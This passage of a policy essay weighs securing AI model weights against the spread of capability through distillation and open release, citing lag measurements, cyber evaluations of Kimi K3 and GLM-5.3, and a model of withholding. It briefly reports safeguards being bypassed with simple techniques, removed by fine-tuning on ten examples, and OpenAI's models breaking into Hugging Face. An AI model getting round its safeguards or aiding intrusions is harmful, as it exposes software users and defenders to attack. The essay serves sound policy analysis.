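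Verifying a training limit would also expose different secrets than verifying a security standard. An inspector who counts chips and measures electricity learns roughly how much a country can train, which its rival may have already estimated. That information is sensitive, but it doesn't help anyone break in. A training agreement would therefore be easier to verify than a security agreement, even though governments would have to give up much more.

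Security and verification are connected, because a country could obey a training limit and still gain a forbidden capability by stealing a model someone else trained. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can monitor how a model is used only if they know about every copy, and they suggest keeping the weights inside closely watched data centres. They list protection against theft among the work that has to start early.

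## Does securing weights matter when capability spreads by distillation and open release?

A standard against theft keeps a model's weights inside the company that trained it, but others can get similar abilities without stealing anything. A few months after an American company releases its best model, another developer, usually a Chinese one, publishes the weights of a model that can do much the same. Rivals also train their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Sceptics conclude that protecting weights only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. The governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seem to agree where hacking is concerned. Lawfare interprets a warning from the alliance to mean that they no longer think they can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users.

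The sceptics are right that securing weights only delays the spread of most capabilities. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and how defenders use it.

### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an equally capable open-weight model will follow six months later. If the new model's weights leak on the day of its release, criminals can find those flaws six months earlier. The damage depends on how many flaws are still unpatched once criminals have this ability. A flaw-month here means one flaw left unpatched for one month after they gain it.

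| How fast defenders fix the flaws | Flaw-months if the weights leak at release | Flaw-months if attackers wait for the open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 a month, starting at release | 33,300 | 330 |
| 200 a month, starting at release | 250,000 | 194,000 |
| 1,500 a month, starting when attackers get the model | 33,300 | 33,300 |

In the first row, defenders need about 6.7 months to fix everything. If the weights leak, the number of unfixed flaws falls steadily from 10,000 to zero, so the total exposure is ½ × 10,000 × 6.7, or about 33,300 flaw-months. If they don't leak, defenders have fixed 9,000 flaws before attackers get the open model, and they fix the rest within three weeks. Securing the weights therefore prevents 99% of the exposure.

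When repairs are slower, security avoids more flaw-months, because more flaws stay open throughout the six months, but it prevents less than a quarter of the damage. If defenders wait for the attacks before they start work, the same damage comes six months later.

The example somewhat overstates the harm of a leak, because a leak also gives the model to defenders who had no access to it. It also treats finding a flaw and fixing it as one step. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 to create this kind of head start. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open-weight model had similar skills. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. *AI can turn public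 security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders therefore have less time than the gap between two models' release dates suggests.

One leak also makes only one model's abilities available early. If every new frontier model leaked within weeks, criminals would always have the latest one and defenders would never get a head start. A security standard protects a whole series of models, so it is worth more than the example implies.

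### When the delay is much longer

People who measure how far open models lag behind closed ones start counting when a closed model becomes public. If a thief takes a model three months before its release and an open equivalent appears six months after the release, the thief gets the capability nine months before it is openly available. This head start matters most for models that companies use internally to speed up their own research.

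The delay could last for years if open developers cannot build an equivalent model or decide not to publish one. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of a model it plans to publish, so a leaked closed model would contain knowledge that no open model had. Governments could also restrict publication. China was reportedly moving in July towards closing its most capable models, although Moonshot published one of them later that month. The argument that everything will soon be public anyway is therefore weakest for the abilities that governments and developers fear most, because they have the most reason to withhold them.

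### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far behind an open model is at release by counting the days since a public closed model first had the same score on a broad index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

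Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months. Mozilla makes open-source software and favours openness, but its report relies partly on Epoch AI's figures. In April CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects what its writers cared about at the time. A test that every new model gets nearly full marks on will also make the gap look small.

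For hacking, the best-measured danger, the lag is somewhat longer than Raschka's figure for the best open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Barry used a different index from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

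### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington more than any other open release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced it on 16 July 2026 as the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion weights, but acknowledged that it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went further, citing a test of website coding in which users preferred K3 to both of those models.

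Britain and the United States then tested how well K3 could hack. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known browser flaws. The best closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a small company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The assessment was preliminary and covered few tests, but it suggests that a model can come close to the frontier in the work customers pay for and remain well behind in a dangerous skill.

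Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. It also released a technical report and some of its training software, according to its statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. An open release can therefore spread methods as well as weights. The licence allows anyone to use and change the model, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Those terms protect Moonshot's income but would do little to stop a criminal from using the model.

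Few people can run K3 themselves, because Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips. Most users will rent it from a hosting company, which could watch for misuse by choice or if the law required it. GLM-5.3's potential for misuse was more worrying. Fasano and colleagues judged that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits from findings that open ones are dangerous, but CAISI also singled out GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September.

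### The dispute over distillation

American officials say Chinese developers have kept up partly by copying. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

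Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three have a stake in the answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the matter.

K3's weak hacking results may be a sign that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the results to an accusation of such distillation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. If Anthropic's service refuses to write attack code, a rival that trains on its answers will learn little about attacks. This is consistent with the results, but Moonshot may also simply have put less effort into hacking. GLM-5.3's much stronger results a month later show that a Chinese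 developer can acquire the skill somehow. Moonshot's technical report suggests that K3 didn't come from distillation alone, since it describes changes that the company says made its training about 2.5 times as efficient, and a company can't get that kind of improvement just by copying a model's answers.

A better test is whether the gap widens as American companies cut off suspected copiers. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure. Two months after the agencies' accusation, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. So far, Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its main source of progress, though it may have collected its training data before any cutoff.

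A security standard can require companies to verify their customers' identities and limit bulk use, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers. Securing the weights also helps limit distillation, because someone who steals them can bypass these controls and query the model without limit, with no account for the developer to close. They can also see the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next word, which are more useful for training a new model than finished answers are.

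### Cheap models and American customers

Falling prices make leaked and published models more useful to whoever holds them, and they weaken the limit that a shortage of computing power puts on criminals. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year. AISI also found that open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

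Low prices also attract ordinary businesses. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

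That could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it wouldn't slow the spread of dangerous abilities. An American model can't be recalled either once its weights are public, and if American open models overtook the Chinese ones, the lag would shrink further.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It compares four ways to handle a model that can help both attackers and defenders:

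- The developer keeps control of access.
- Chosen defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it later.
- The developer publishes the weights with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- The developer publishes the weights with hardly any safeguards.

If the developer withholds the model, others look for substitutes. They may steal the weights, distill the model, or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a good enough substitute at a rate λS and ordinary defenders at a rate λD. The average wait is one divided by the rate. In the starting case, λS is 0.95 a year and λD is 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Commey stresses that these numbers are illustrative.

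The chance that a group has found a substitute for the model after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. After one year, the chance is 61% for attackers and 50% for defenders. Publishing the model immediately would raise both to 100%, so defenders would gain more if the model is equally useful to both. Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

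This doesn't prove that publishing is better, because casual criminals have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly everything from a release, and nobody can undo a release. Commey therefore adds up the benefits and harms of each policy under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. Controlled access did best when casual misuse was severe. In the starting case, the head start for defenders came out slightly ahead.

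The percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on Commey's assumptions. Testing a wider range of assumptions raised the share of cases that controlled access won from 18% to 32%. Commey considers the most consequential structural assumption to be that openness always brings larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access. Commey varies the size of that advantage but never which policy has it. Controlled access won almost a third of cases when the advantage was small and about 6% when it was large. Somebody who thinks a widely available hacking model would do ordinary users more harm than good would reject this assumption, and therefore the ranking that depends on it.

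Commey's model can also show what a standard against theft would achieve, because the rates for separate routes add up. If theft and leaks account for 0.25 of the attackers' annual rate of 0.95, perfect security would cut that rate to 0.70, the same as the defenders'. The attackers' average wait would grow by about four and a half months, a useful but modest gain. If nobody publishes the capability or can distill it, theft and leaks are the only routes left. The average wait is then four years, and perfect security would leave attackers with no way to get the capability.

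The effect on a short head start is smaller. If chosen defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that one of them is ready before attackers have the model is:

μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

With Commey's μ of 2.5 and a six-month head start, the chance is about 60%. Perfect protection against theft would raise it only to 62%, because the other routes stay open. Doubling μ, the repair rate, would raise it to about 80% with no change in security.

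However, Commey's calculation leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, and trusted recipients seem to have been the source of both the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. Defenders keep their head start only if everyone who holds the weights keeps them secure, or if the developer lets defenders use the model without giving them the weights. Commey's recommendations include handling the weights securely before release.

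### The case for openness

Open models also help defenders directly. Commey recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The closed models refused because the material contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. One incident can't show how often this happens. A closed developer could offer an emergency service to defenders it has checked, but a defender who already has the weights doesn't have to ask for access during an attack.

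Mozilla gives examples of people the large companies serve badly. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava without a signal. AISI, which works on misuse risks, says open weights also make some safety research possible, including its own.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader argument on behalf of poorer countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A country without those chips can't train an advanced model, but it can adapt one that somebody else has published. The paradox, in Gomes's view, is that restricting open models without offering an alternative would make such countries more dependent on foreign companies and push use into places nobody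 supervises.

The argument about dependence is strong. The evidence that dangerous use would move out of sight is weaker, because it mostly concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots. Gomes also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Retraining can therefore remove the safeguards of closed models too, but OpenAI can at least inspect what customers upload and close their accounts.

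Gomes agrees with Commey that withholding weights can hurt the wrong people, but proposes a different remedy. Developers would publish weights widely, the chips that run them would record or limit dangerous uses, and an international body with some of the IAEA's functions would oversee the system. States can't yet rely on such checks, and older chips already in use would lack the necessary features. Until that changes, the proposal is more a reason to develop better chips than to publish every model.

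### Releasing models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tying a model's openness to how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay freely downloadable. Only approved researchers would receive a model above an agreed danger threshold, much as some medical databases restrict access to patients' records. Others could study it in a closed environment without seeing the weights. Government AI institutes would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe to open.

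Tiered release suits the evidence better than a single rule for all models. It would let a Māori broadcaster keep its tools while delaying the release of a model like GLM-5.3. But Meta limited LLaMA to approved researchers, and it still leaked. Every approved researcher would need security as good as the developer's, so tiered release depends on a standard against theft.

It also needs developers everywhere to take part. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic added safeguards to its Opus 4 model in 2025 because it feared the model could help with biological weapons. They note that DeepSeek, meanwhile, published a model that did better on general tests. Those tests didn't measure biological danger, so the two models may not have been equally risky. Still, one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model.

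### Rules on theft and rules on release

A national or allied standard against theft can't stop a developer in a country outside it from publishing its own model's weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists three key open-weight models from February to July 2026, all from Zhipu and Moonshot, Chinese companies that American inspectors can't reach. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of the next such model but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

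Only an international rule could stop capability from spreading through open release, and few governments want one. China promotes open models abroad as a way to share AI's benefits, and its draft export controls exempt what developers have already published. American policy has also supported open-weight models since July 2025. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Countries that can't train their own models would lose most from a strict rule, and they would have good reason to suspect that it mainly protected the leading countries' advantage.

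A standard against theft is easier to agree on because it leaves each government free to decide what its companies may publish. It also keeps theft from overriding that decision. A developer that plans to publish a model can first test it, remove dangerous knowledge and warn software makers, but not if the model leaks first, so even Moonshot has reason to guard a model until it is ready.

Without banning anything, governments could ask developers to give notice before publishing the weights of a very capable model. Moonshot in effect gave eleven days' notice with Kimi K3 by offering it first as an online service, and British and American testers published their assessment four days before the weights came out. Eleven days is enough for a quick test but much too short to fix the weaknesses a dangerous model could exploit. A useful notice period would probably have to last months, and a company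 only months ahead of its competitors would resist it.
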